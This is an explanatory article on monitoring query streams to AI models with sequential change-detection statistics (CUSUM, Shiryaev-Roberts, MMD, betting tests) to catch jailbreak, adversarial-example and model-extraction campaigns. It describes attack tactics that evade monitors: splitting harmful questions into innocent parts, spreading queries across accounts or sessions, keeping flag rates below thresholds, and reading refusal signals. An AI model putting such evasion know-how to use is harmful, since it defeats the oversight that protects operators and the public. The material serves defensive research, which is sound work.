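# Detecting probing campaigns against deployed AI models with sequential change detection

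## What is a probing campaign, and why watch the whole stream of queries?

A probing campaign is a series of queries, from one account or many, that an attacker uses to learn how to defeat or copy an AI model that someone else runs. The attacker cannot inspect the model's internals and has to use the same interface as any customer, so most campaigns take a lot of trial and error. Each attempt appears in the query stream, the time-ordered queries that a monitor sees. The company running the model can check those queries one at a time, and it can also check whether the stream as a whole has started to look different. Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics for detecting such a change quickly while raising few false alarms. The goal is to raise the alarm before the attacker has what they want.

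### What an attacker can see

Security researchers call this black-box access. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface everyone else uses.

The response to a query depends on the model. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, returns a label and sometimes a confidence score. A chat model returns text, sometimes with log probabilities (numbers showing how likely the model rated each piece of its answer), or refuses. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a separate safety classifier cuts off an answer from the company's chat model Claude, the interface returns a refusal signal, a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. When Claude itself declines, the user gets only ordinary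 text. Developers need these details to build working products, but an attacker can use them to tell which layer of defence stopped the request.

Scores are not always available. Microsoft, for example, did not support log probabilities on the OpenAI o3-generation reasoning models it hosted in 2025. Withholding scores slows an attacker, because a score shows whether a small change to the input helped even when the label stays the same, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Attacks are still possible without scores. NIST lists attacks that use scores and attacks that use only the final label, and names the number of queries as the main difficulty for both.

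Outsiders need all this trial and error because they don't have the model's weights, so they can't calculate the gradient, which shows in which direction to change an input to make the model err. They have to estimate that direction by sending slightly different versions of the input and comparing the answers.

### Three aims

Finding an input that a classifier gets wrong is the oldest of the aims; by 2004, researchers had shown that simple spam filters were vulnerable to it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual definition for images. An adversarial example is an altered input $x'$ that is close to a natural input $x$, so that $d(x,x')<\varepsilon$ for some distance measure $d$, but gets a different label, $f(x)\neq f(x')$. The attacker searches in small steps from one candidate to the next and, when the model returns only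 labels, also has to sample many points around each candidate to find which way to step. The resulting queries are therefore largely near-copies of one another.

An attacker targeting a chat model usually wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People write jailbreaks by hand, but software can also search for them in a loop where one model proposes prompts, the target answers, and a third model grades the answers. The attacker's queries often include many failed attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an automated attack called BPJ that found jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the models Anthropic uses to screen conversations. BPJ was hard to stop in any individual interaction, but it set off many flags while it searched, so the institute concludes that defenders also need to monitor interactions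 in batches.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. When the second model is smaller or weaker, this is usually called distillation, which is also a common and legitimate technique. Every query in an extraction campaign can be an ordinary question that the model is right to answer, and the attacker gains more as the answers accumulate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of extraction through thousands of fraudulent accounts, gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its findings in real data. No sensible filter would block that prompt on its own, but the company says the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting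 the same narrow ability.

Some attacks leave no trail of queries because the attacker practises on a substitute model and sends only the finished input to the real one. Chen and colleagues call these zero-query attacks and say their detector cannot catch them. NIST notes that attackers can readily use openly downloadable models to practise attacks on closed chat models. Watching the stream works, if at all, only against attackers who need the target's feedback or its answers.

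### One query at a time, or all of them together

A hypothetical customer, account 5521, uses a service that labels photographs of road signs. One afternoon the account sends 400 photographs of the same stop sign, each differing from the last by a faint speckle that a person would not notice. The service labels the first 399 "stop sign" and the last one "speed limit".

A filter that checks each query separately can't detect this campaign, because every picture is a normal picture of a road sign. A stricter filter wouldn't help, since it would have to reject normal pictures of stop signs.

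A stateful detector keeps earlier queries, or a summary of them, and compares each new query with them. Most customers of this service send pictures of different signs, so account 5521 looks odd within a few dozen queries. Even weak evidence adds up quickly across queries. If a near-copy is only twice as probable from an attacker as from an ordinary customer, one near-copy means very little, but ten in a row would be about a thousand times as probable under attack if they were independent ($2^{10}=1024$).

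Hundreds of near-identical queries can have a single innocent explanation. For example, a customer may have a camera on a tripod that sends a frame every second. To a detector that only measures similarity, this customer looks much the same as one who is probing the model. The same problem arises with model extraction. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like somebody copying it.

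An experiment with chat models shows how judging queries one at a time can miss misuse. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that models with safety training refuse and weak models get wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time, mostly because it refused. Then a weak model without safeguards split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to GPT-5, and combined the replies into an answer. This attack got 45% of the questions right. A weak model also gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, so the true gain is smaller than the difference between the two figures. The parts of a split question were also much harder for a classifier to detect than ordinary jailbreak prompts.

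### Four levels of monitoring

"The stream" can mean several things, depending on whose queries the monitor puts together.

The narrowest option is to monitor a single conversation. Detectors at this level read each new message in the context of earlier ones, so they can catch a user who works up to a forbidden request over several turns. But they keep no record across conversations, while an attacker can carry results from one to the next. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this on nine models, using two harmful tasks divided into steps. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the steps went into one prompt, in 26% when the steps followed one another in a conversation, and in 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. Splitting the task made no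 real difference for two of the nine models.

An account-level monitor combines everything one user sends. Isak and Dressman's detector, for example, keeps a permanent inventory of the harmful components each user ID has obtained, and flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of what some known attack requires. Harmless sessions don't change the inventory, so an attacker gains little by padding the account with ordinary chat. But the design assumes that the attacker stays on one account. If the owner of account 5521 spreads the 400 photographs over 40 accounts, each account shows only ten near-copies, which may well be a normal number.

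Then the monitor has to look at groups of accounts. It doesn't know which accounts belong together, so it has to infer the groups, often from the queries themselves. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) cluster each request with similar requests from other users, and have a language model read the requests in a cluster together once enough suspicion has built up. But innocent users form groups too. Khilar mentions homework deadlines, which send hundreds of students to the same problems, and companies whose scripts send one template from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than all of these innocent groups.

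The widest level of monitoring is the whole service. The monitor pools all the queries that arrive in a time window and tests whether the mixture has shifted away from benign traffic, meaning queries from users who are not part of any campaign. This requires no assumptions about which accounts are working together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) takes this approach. In one of its tests, the detector caught 84% of attacked windows when the attacker supplied 5% of the traffic, and all of them once the attacker supplied 10%. Those are large shares. Khilar's simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, which would be 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000. An alarm at this level also doesn't identify which accounts are involved.

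No one has shown that any one level of monitoring is best. Monitoring more traffic together makes it harder for an attacker to hide by splitting up their queries, but it also mixes those queries with more from other users, which makes them harder to detect.

### Late alarms and false alarms

A monitor can fail by raising the alarm late or by raising a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of queries, or the time, between the start of a campaign and the alarm. A false alarm flags an account that is not running a campaign.

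Catching attackers sooner usually means stopping more legitimate customers. If the road-sign service acts after five near-copies, it will stop account 5521 almost at once, along with a fair number of paying customers. If it waits for 300, it will stop few customers but leave the attacker only 100 queries short of success. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues plot this tradeoff, with the harmful turns an attacker completes before detection on one axis and the benign conversations refused on the other. When the monitor misses a campaign, they count the campaign's full length as the delay. Otherwise, a detector could look fast by catching only the easy cases.

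Khilar uses a classical result by the statistician Abraham Wald to estimate that the best possible test takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average to detect a campaign, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability that the defender accepts and $D$ measures how far a week with a campaign differs from a week without one. By that formula, cutting $\alpha$ from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the wait by only half. Halving $D$ doubles the wait, and an attacker can try to do this by imitating ordinary users. The formula assumes that weeks are independent and that the defender knows what both kinds of week look like, and neither assumption is quite true of real traffic.

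How quickly an alarm must come depends on the attacker's aim. Someone searching for an altered stop sign that a classifier misreads gains nothing until a query works, so any alarm before then is in time if the company acts on it. According to NIST, some recent attacks on classifiers need fewer than 1,000 queries, so there may be little time to raise one. Similarly, someone searching for a jailbreak has nothing until one works, but a jailbreak that works on many requests remains useful after the company closes the account. Someone extracting a model collects useful answers throughout, so an alarm halfway through still leaves them with half the answers.

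An alarm does not necessarily end a campaign. Chen and colleagues assume that a banned attacker continues from a new account, which requires another phone number or new card details. They therefore count how many times the detector catches an attack before it succeeds. On this view, the defender wins by making the campaign too expensive to finish.

### Similarity scores are not change detection

Many stateful detectors keep a running similarity score and make little use of the formal theory of change detection. A typical one, by Chen and colleagues, stores each user's recent images in compressed form, measures the average distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the store, and raises the alarm when that distance falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. Seven years later, *Enhancing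 Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still starts from query similarity and measures the number of queries until detection by experiment. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues add up the highest suspicion scores in a cluster and compare the sum with a threshold tuned on separate data.

These are reasonable engineering methods, but none has a theory to predict how long it will take to raise an alarm. Formal change detection starts with a description of benign traffic and a description of attack traffic. It weighs each query by how much more probable it is under attack than in benign traffic, and derives the expected delay for a chosen rate of false alarms. The drawback is that someone has to supply both descriptions. Khilar is unusual in applying the theory to queries sent to AI models, but even there the reported detection rates come from scoring each week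 against thresholds from past weeks.

It is harder to say what the large companies run. Anthropic mentions classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for spotting coordinated accounts, but does not explain how any of them work. For the published detectors, at least, good test results for a similarity score do not show that the formulas of change detection hold on real traffic, and the guarantees from those formulas do not apply to similarity scores.

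## How does sequential change detection raise an alarm, and how fast can it be?

Formal change detection gives every query a weight, adds the weights up, and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. The weight is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under attack than in benign traffic:

$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

Here $x_t$ is whatever the monitor records about query $t$, and it has distribution $f_0$ in benign traffic and $f_1$ during a campaign. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

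Suppose a safety classifier flags 1% of benign queries and 10% of attack queries, and the monitor sees only the flags. A flag adds $\ln(0.10/0.01)=2.303$ to the total, and an unflagged query adds $\ln(0.90/0.99)=-0.095$, so cancelling one flag takes 25 unflagged queries.

Over a long stretch, the average weight per query determines whether the total rises or falls. This average is $0.01\times2.303-0.99\times0.095=-0.071$ in benign traffic and $0.10\times2.303-0.90\times0.095=0.144$ under attack. The average under attack is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, written $D(f_1\|f_0)$. Whenever the two distributions differ, the average is negative in benign traffic and positive under attack, so the total tends to fall until a campaign starts and rise afterwards.

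### Wald's test, and why it isn't enough

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) addresses a simpler problem, deciding which of two distributions produced the whole stream. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares the running total $S_n=\ell_1+\dots+\ell_n$ with two thresholds. The test stops with the verdict "attack" if the total reaches the upper threshold and "benign" if it reaches the lower one. Until then, it takes another observation. Thresholds of about $\pm\ln 99=\pm4.6$ hold both error rates near 1%. With the classifier above, a decision takes about 31 queries on average if the account is attacking and 63 if it is benign, ignoring how far the total overshoots a threshold.

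Wald and Wolfowitz proved that among all tests with the same error rates, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

But someone may behave normally for 10,000 queries and then start probing, or may buy an account with a clean history. Wald's test would have cleared that account after about 60 queries and stopped. Deleting the lower line doesn't help much, because the total keeps falling during normal use, so a longer clean history could let more probing go undetected. After 10,000 benign queries the total is about −713, and a campaign that adds 0.144 per query needs roughly 4,900 queries just to bring it back to zero.

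### Page's CUSUM

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy for quality control in factories. Until then, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), the standard tool was Walter Shewhart's control chart, which compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores earlier ones, just as a filter checks queries one at a time. Applied to the classifier's flags, a Shewhart chart would have to raise an alarm at every flag, giving one false alarm per 100 benign queries.

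Page's rule follows from asking when the campaign began. Suppose it began at query $k$. Everything before $k$ is equally probable with or without the campaign, so those queries cancel, and the evidence for "a campaign since $k$" against "no campaign" is

$$\ell_k+\ell_{k+1}+\dots+\ell_t$$

Nobody knows $k$, so take the value that makes this sum largest, and allow the empty sum, zero, for the possibility that nothing has started yet. Call the result $W_t$. When the next query arrives, the best starting point is either the old one, with the new weight added to its sum, or no starting point at all. That gives

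$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell_t),\qquad W_0=0$$

with an alarm as soon as $W_t\ge h$ for some threshold $h$. This is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

The zero in the formula resets the total whenever it would go negative, so an attacker can't build up credit by behaving well. TU Berlin's course text *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the rule as a series of Wald tests, each with its lower threshold at zero, where a test that finds no attack is followed by a new test instead of a final decision. CUSUM also needs little memory, because the monitor stores only one number per stream.

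### A sample path by hand

Set $h=13.8$, for reasons that come below. In this made-up stream, the campaign starts at query 41.

| Query | What happens | $W_t$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | no flags | 0 |
| 10 | flag on a benign query | 2.30 |
| 11–34 | no flags | falls to 0.02 |
| 35–40 | no flags | 0 |
| 41–46 | campaign begins, no flags yet | 0 |
| 47 | flag | 2.30 |
| 52 | flag | 4.22 |
| 68 | flag | 5.10 |
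| 71 | flag | 7.21 |
| 85 | flag | 8.27 |
| 96 | flag | 9.62 |
| 99 | flag | 11.73 |
| 113 | flag | 12.80 |
| 124 | flag | 14.15, alarm |

After the flag at query 47, the total is 2.303. The next four queries are unflagged and reduce it by 0.381, to 1.921 (calculated from unrounded values). The flag at query 52 then raises it to 4.224.

The alarm comes on the campaign's 84th query, after nine flags. No single flag would justify suspending an account, and the benign flag at query 10 had no lasting effect. Investigators can also estimate when the campaign began, because its most likely starting point is the last time the total was zero. Here that estimate is query 47, six queries after the actual start.

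### How rare are false alarms?

When there is no campaign, CUSUM processes an average of at least $e^h$ queries before it raises a false alarm. Setting the threshold $h$ to $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$ therefore makes that average at least one million queries.

The proof is short. In place of the best starting point, add up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point. The sum, $R_t$, obeys

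$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t},\qquad R_0=0$$

In benign traffic, the likelihood ratio $e^{\ell_t}$ of a single query averages exactly 1. In the example, it is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0.909 with probability 0.99. So $R_t$ grows by one per query on average, and an alarm that requires $R_t$ to reach $e^h$ takes at least $e^h$ queries on average. CUSUM's total is the logarithm of the largest term in the sum $R_t$, so it can't reach $h$ before $R_t$ reaches $e^h$.

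The bound is conservative. In the example, the total leaves zero about once every 130 benign queries, and only about one in 230,000 of those excursions reaches 13.8, so the true average run before a false alarm is around 30 million queries. A defender who used simulation to set that average to one million queries would choose a threshold near $h=10.4$.

The average run is the average waiting time before a false alarm, so an average run of one million means roughly one false alarm per million benign queries for as long as the monitor runs. It does not mean that an innocent customer has a one-in-a-million chance of ever setting off an alarm.

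### How fast is detection?

Once the campaign has started, the total climbs by $D$ per query on average, so it needs about $h/D$ queries to reach the threshold. In the example that is $13.8/0.144$, or about 96 queries. This estimate leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. The last flag usually carries the total past the threshold, which adds about six queries, and the reset stops the total from dipping below zero early on, which removes about seven.

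Individual campaigns vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 50 queries, so an alarm after 50 or 150 would be unremarkable. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which CUSUM detects a tiny shift in noisy data after 60 readings. The formula would suggest a few hundred, so that run was lucky.

As in Khilar's estimate, a stricter limit on false alarms adds little delay, but weak separation adds a lot. The following table gives the delays for a classifier that always flags 1% of benign queries.

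| Attack queries flagged | Relative entropy per query | Delay, average run 10,000 | Delay, average run 1 million | Delay, average run 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 3,530 | 4,710 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 223 | 335 | 446 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
| 20% | 0.429 | 21 | 32 | 43 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 16 queries to the detection delay in the 10% row, because the number of queries before a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it. If the classifier flags 2% of attack queries instead of 10%, the delay is 37 times as long.

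Gary Lorden and later Tze Leung Lai proved that any rule with an average run to false alarm of $\gamma$ has a worst-case delay of at least about $\ln\gamma/D$ when $\gamma$ is large. Each attack query supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms rare requires $\ln\gamma$ units before stopping. A defender who wants much faster detection has to record something more informative about each query. For example, the classifier's raw score has a relative entropy at least as high as that of its yes-or-no flag, so it might separate the two kinds of traffic better.

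In practice, the monitor rarely has the true log-likelihood ratio and uses a learned score instead. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) calculates how much this slows detection. The result applies to any bounded score, shifted so that its value $Y$ averages below zero before the change and above zero after it. Let $\omega$ be the positive number for which $e^{\omega Y}$ averages 1 before the change. A CUSUM that adds up $Y$ then has a delay of about $\ln\gamma/I$, where $I$ is $\omega$ times the average of $Y$ after the change. $I$ is never more than $D$, and it equals $D$ only when the score is a rescaled and shifted copy of the log-likelihood ratio. A CUSUM can therefore use a similarity score, but its delay will usually be longer than the bound.

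Itkin compares detectors with this floor on the task of detecting when a language model starts making things up. Delay is measured in tokens, the word fragments that such models produce. With an estimated $D$ of 3.5 per token and an average run of 100 tokens, the floor is 1.3 tokens. The learned detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught less than a third of them; counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes the largest part of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the available relative entropy. The floor, $h/D$, is uncertain because the estimate of $D$ comes from a simple bell-curve model of the data, and a CUSUM built on that same model needed 41 tokens.

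### In what sense is CUSUM the best rule?

No rule is fastest for every starting time. A monitor that always raises its alarm at query 1,000 immediately detects a campaign that starts then, but it gives a false alarm if the campaign starts later and a late one if it starts earlier. Statisticians therefore compare rules by their worst-case performance, but disagree about how to define the worst case.

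Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the most pessimistic view. Let $\tau$ be the time of the alarm and $n$ the first attack query, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the average when the campaign starts at $n$. Lorden's criterion is

$$\sup_{n\ge1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_n\!\left[(\tau-n)^+\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}\right]$$

This is the average delay for the worst starting time combined with the worst history of queries before it. "Ess sup" is a maximum that ignores histories of probability zero, and the plus sign counts an alarm before the campaign as zero delay. The aim is to minimize this worst-case delay while keeping the average run to false alarm at or above $\gamma$. Lorden showed that CUSUM does so in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM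 is exactly optimal under this criterion at every false-alarm level. Strictly, the result is about a version of the total that can dip below zero for one step, but the two versions cross any positive threshold at the same moment.

The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves the total at zero just as the campaign begins. In the running example, the total is at zero for about three quarters of benign traffic, so the worst-case average of 96 queries is also close to what a defender would normally see.

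Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, proposed a milder criterion, which averages over histories and keeps only the worst starting time:

$$\sup_{n\ge1}\ \mathbb{E}_n\!\left[\tau-n\mid \tau\ge n\right]$$

The natural rule here is Shiryaev-Roberts, which raises an alarm when the sum $R_t$ from the false-alarm proof reaches a threshold. It gives weight to every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM uses only the one that best fits the data. As false alarms become rare, its delay stays within a constant of the best possible delay. Pollak started the sum at a carefully chosen random number instead of zero, which shrinks that gap to zero in the limit.

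*Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) gives the first general solution to Pollak's problem at a fixed false-alarm level, which had been open for four decades. It describes a rule by the probability that the rule is still running after each possible history, which turns the search for the best rule into a linear optimization. The resulting rules update a sum much like $R_t$, except that the amount added at each step and the alarm threshold can both vary with time. For some models with yes-or-no observations, like the classifier's flags, Tajer finds the exact optimum in closed form. In one of these models, the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a fixed threshold, even with the best fixed starting value.

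When false alarms are rare, CUSUM and all the Shiryaev-Roberts variants have a delay of about $\ln\gamma/D$. These refinements change the delay much less than any error in $D$ does.

### If the defender knows how often campaigns start

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the starting time as random. In the standard version, a campaign that has not begun yet begins at the next query with a fixed probability $\rho$. The monitor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability $p_t$ that the campaign is under way:

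$$p_t=\frac{\tilde p\,e^{\ell_t}}{\tilde p\,e^{\ell_t}+1-\tilde p},\qquad \tilde p=p_{t-1}+(1-p_{t-1})\rho$$

Shiryaev's solution is to raise an alarm as soon as $p_t$ passes a fixed level. Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* dates this rule to 1963. It has the shortest average delay among rules with the same probability of a false alarm. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, it becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts rule.

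People can act on the output directly. If the monitor stops at $p_t\ge0.99$ and the model is right, the chance that the alarm is false is at most 1%. But the model needs a credible $\rho$, and it assumes that every stream eventually turns into an attack, which doesn't describe ordinary customers well. The prior also saves little time when campaigns are rare. With $\rho$ at one in 100,000, the evidence has to raise the odds of a campaign from about 1:100,000 to 99:1, a factor of about ten million. With the example classifier, that again takes on the order of 100 queries.

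### Choosing a rule

Moustakides (2008) argues in *Sequential change detection revisited* that the choice of delay criterion depends on what can trigger the change. Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria assume that the starting time is independent of the data the monitor has seen so far, while Lorden's allows that data to trigger the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the same result as a game against an adversary who picks the starting time. The defender faces Lorden's delay if the adversary has seen the observations, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how the detection rule performs.

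Attackers fall somewhere between these two cases. They know what their own account has sent, and a service that reports when a classifier has cut off an answer lets them see at least some of the flags. Lorden's criterion and CUSUM are therefore better suited to monitoring accounts, especially since their pessimism has so little downside. Pollak's criterion makes more sense when the monitor pools traffic from a whole service, because one attacker can't see everybody else's queries. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule also suits pooled traffic because it is exactly optimal when a campaign arrives after a very long time in which the monitor has already raised and cleared many false alarms, which is roughly the situation in a large service. Shiryaev's own rule is worth using if the company has reliable records of how often campaigns start.

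Moustakides warns that testing detectors by simulating an attack at an arbitrary point, unrelated to the data, amounts to adopting the more restrictive assumption, so the test will favour the rules that rely on it.

### What the formulas assume

All the numbers above depend on knowing both distributions, which are the 1% and 10% flag rates in the example. With those weights, the total drifts upwards if the classifier flags more than about 4% of an account's queries, and downwards if it flags fewer. A campaign with a flag rate of 3% would therefore push the total down on average, and CUSUM might not catch it for a very long time. A legitimate security researcher with a constant flag rate of 5% would set off a false alarm after a little over 400 queries on average. Statisticians have methods for unknown attack distributions, but these detect changes more slowly or need more computation.

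The basic theory also assumes that observations are independent, but real queries come in bursts. Six flags in a row are enough to raise the statistic from zero to the threshold of 13.8. If flags are independent and 1% of benign queries are flagged, the chance that six given benign queries are all flagged is one in a trillion. But suppose the overall rate is still 1% and each benign flag has an even chance of being followed by another, perhaps because the customer is writing a crime novel. Runs of six or more then occur about once every 6,400 queries, so false alarms are far more frequent than the promised average of one per million queries. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Lai's extension of the theory to dependent data, in which each weight compares the probability of the new observation with and without a campaign, given everything before it. The bound $e^h$ still holds, but the defender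 needs a model of how customers' queries depend on one another, which is much harder to get than a flag rate.

The change also has to be abrupt and lasting. An attacker who needs only 30 queries will usually finish before a detector with an average delay of 96 queries raises an alarm. If the attacker then returns to ordinary use, the total falls by 0.071 per query until it reaches zero, erasing the evidence. A campaign that builds up slowly has no clear starting point, and its early queries carry less evidence than $D$ implies.

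Finally, the attacker must not react to monitoring. Under Lorden's criterion, the attacker can choose when the campaign starts, but the queries must follow $f_1$ from then on. A factory machine that has gone out of adjustment meets this condition, but an attacker who suspects monitoring can send different queries.

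## What if the attack is unknown and ordinary traffic keeps changing?

CUSUM needs the distributions of both benign and attack traffic, and a defender rarely has both. The next campaign may not resemble any earlier one, and benign traffic collected in spring may poorly represent benign traffic in autumn. Statisticians have good methods for handling an unknown attack, but changing benign traffic is harder to handle.

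### Estimating the attack from the stream

In the running example, a CUSUM designed for a 10% flag rate can miss a campaign with a 3% flag rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two fixes, both of which replace the single attack distribution $f_1$ with a family of candidates $f_\theta$. Here, $\theta$ is the unknown flag rate under attack.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) uses whichever candidate fits best:

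$$G_t=\max_{k\le t}\ \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t}\ln\frac{f_\theta(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

CUSUM maximises its total over the starting point $k$, and GLR also maximises over $\theta$. With a true rate of 3%, the relative entropy is 0.013 per query, so a threshold of 13.8 would give a delay of about 1,050 queries. The real delay is somewhat longer, because maximising over $\theta$ lets the total climb higher by chance, and the threshold has to rise to compensate.

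GLR also needs more memory and computing time than CUSUM. The best-fitting $\theta$ changes with every query, so in general the monitor can't keep a single running number. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. Looking back over only the last $W$ queries solves this, but the best $W$ depends on the size of the change, which the defender doesn't know.

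The mixture approach averages over the candidates instead of picking the best one. Suppose a defender runs four CUSUMs, designed for attack flag rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, converts each total $W$ back into a likelihood ratio $e^W$, and raises the alarm when the average of the four ratios reaches one million. The average is at least a quarter of the largest ratio, so the alarm comes at the latest when one ratio reaches four million, which corresponds to a total of 15.2 instead of 13.8. If one of the four rates is right, detection takes about a tenth longer than it would if the defender knew which one. If the true rate is 3%, which is not among the four, the CUSUM designed for 2% still rises by 0.011 per query on average and reaches 15.2 in about 1,400 queries.

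### Comparing samples of queries

Flags are easy to describe with a family of distributions, but the text of a query is not. A monitor can instead turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare a sample of incoming queries with a sample of benign ones. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

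Here $x$ and $x'$ are incoming queries, $y$ and $y'$ are benign ones, and the kernel $k$ is a similarity function that is large for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, an incoming query is on average as similar to a benign query as to another incoming one, and the terms cancel. The terms don't cancel if the incoming queries cluster somewhere new, so detecting the attack doesn't require a description of it.

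*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) replaces the likelihood ratio with an MMD-based statistic and derives bounds on the detection delay and the time to a false alarm. An unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ averages zero on benign traffic, so a CUSUM of these estimates needs a small constant subtracted from each one, or the total would wander upwards even without an attack.

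*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applies the same measure to each window of traffic separately and sets the threshold by comparing benign windows with one another. This is easy to run, but because nothing accumulates between windows, a campaign that stays just below the threshold can continue undetected indefinitely. Both versions also react to any change in what people ask, even a harmless one.

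### Learned scores

A defender who has examples of past attacks can train a classifier to tell them from benign queries. If the training set is half attack and half benign, and the classifier gives a query probability $q$ of being an attack, then $\ln(q/(1-q))$ estimates the log-likelihood ratio. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) tests this in a CUSUM, using networks trained on 500 or 2,500 examples of each kind. The larger set helped because it had enough rare events for the network to learn how to weight them. Rare events matter a great deal here because a false alarm that occurs once in a million queries is itself a rare event.

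The score must average below zero on benign traffic and above zero under attack, but it doesn't have to be an accurate log-likelihood ratio. Suppose the benign average is $+0.01$. The total then climbs steadily even without an attack, and a threshold of 13.8 produces a false alarm about every 1,400 queries. Doubling the threshold only doubles the number of queries between false alarms, whereas with a negative average it would roughly square that number. If the average under attack is negative, detection depends on a chance run of high scores.

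Itkin treats a recurrent neural network that detects hallucinations as a CUSUM with learned increments. Subtracting the midpoint between the average scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens makes it meet the condition. The condition can fail badly in practice. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM on harmfulness scores raised an alarm in 12% of conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15% of those that didn't.

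### Betting against benign traffic

Anytime-valid tests instead guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level $\alpha$, however long the test runs. They are easiest to understand as gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each query that the traffic isn't benign. If it is benign, the odds are fair, so the gambler's wealth $M_t$ doesn't grow on average. Statisticians call such a process a martingale, or a supermartingale if the odds may also be worse than fair. In the running example, betting on a 10% flag rate means multiplying the wealth by each query's likelihood ratio, which averages exactly 1 in benign traffic.

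The monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P_0\left(M_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into an average profit, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $p$, then $p/\alpha\le1$, so $p\le\alpha$. For $\alpha=1\%$, the alarm sounds when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 units.

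Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, combines this with a mixture. The setting is an AI agent that has passed a safety assessment and now carries out up to $H$ tasks, any of which may end in a violation. Let $K_t$ be the number of violations in the first $t$ tasks and $p_0$ the highest rate that counts as normal. The monitor computes

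$$M_t=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t},\qquad r_j=p_0+j\,\frac{1-p_0}{H+1}$$

and permanently stops the agent once $M_t\ge1/\alpha$. The gambler has split the money equally among $H$ bets, each on a different violation rate $r_j$ between $p_0$ and 1.

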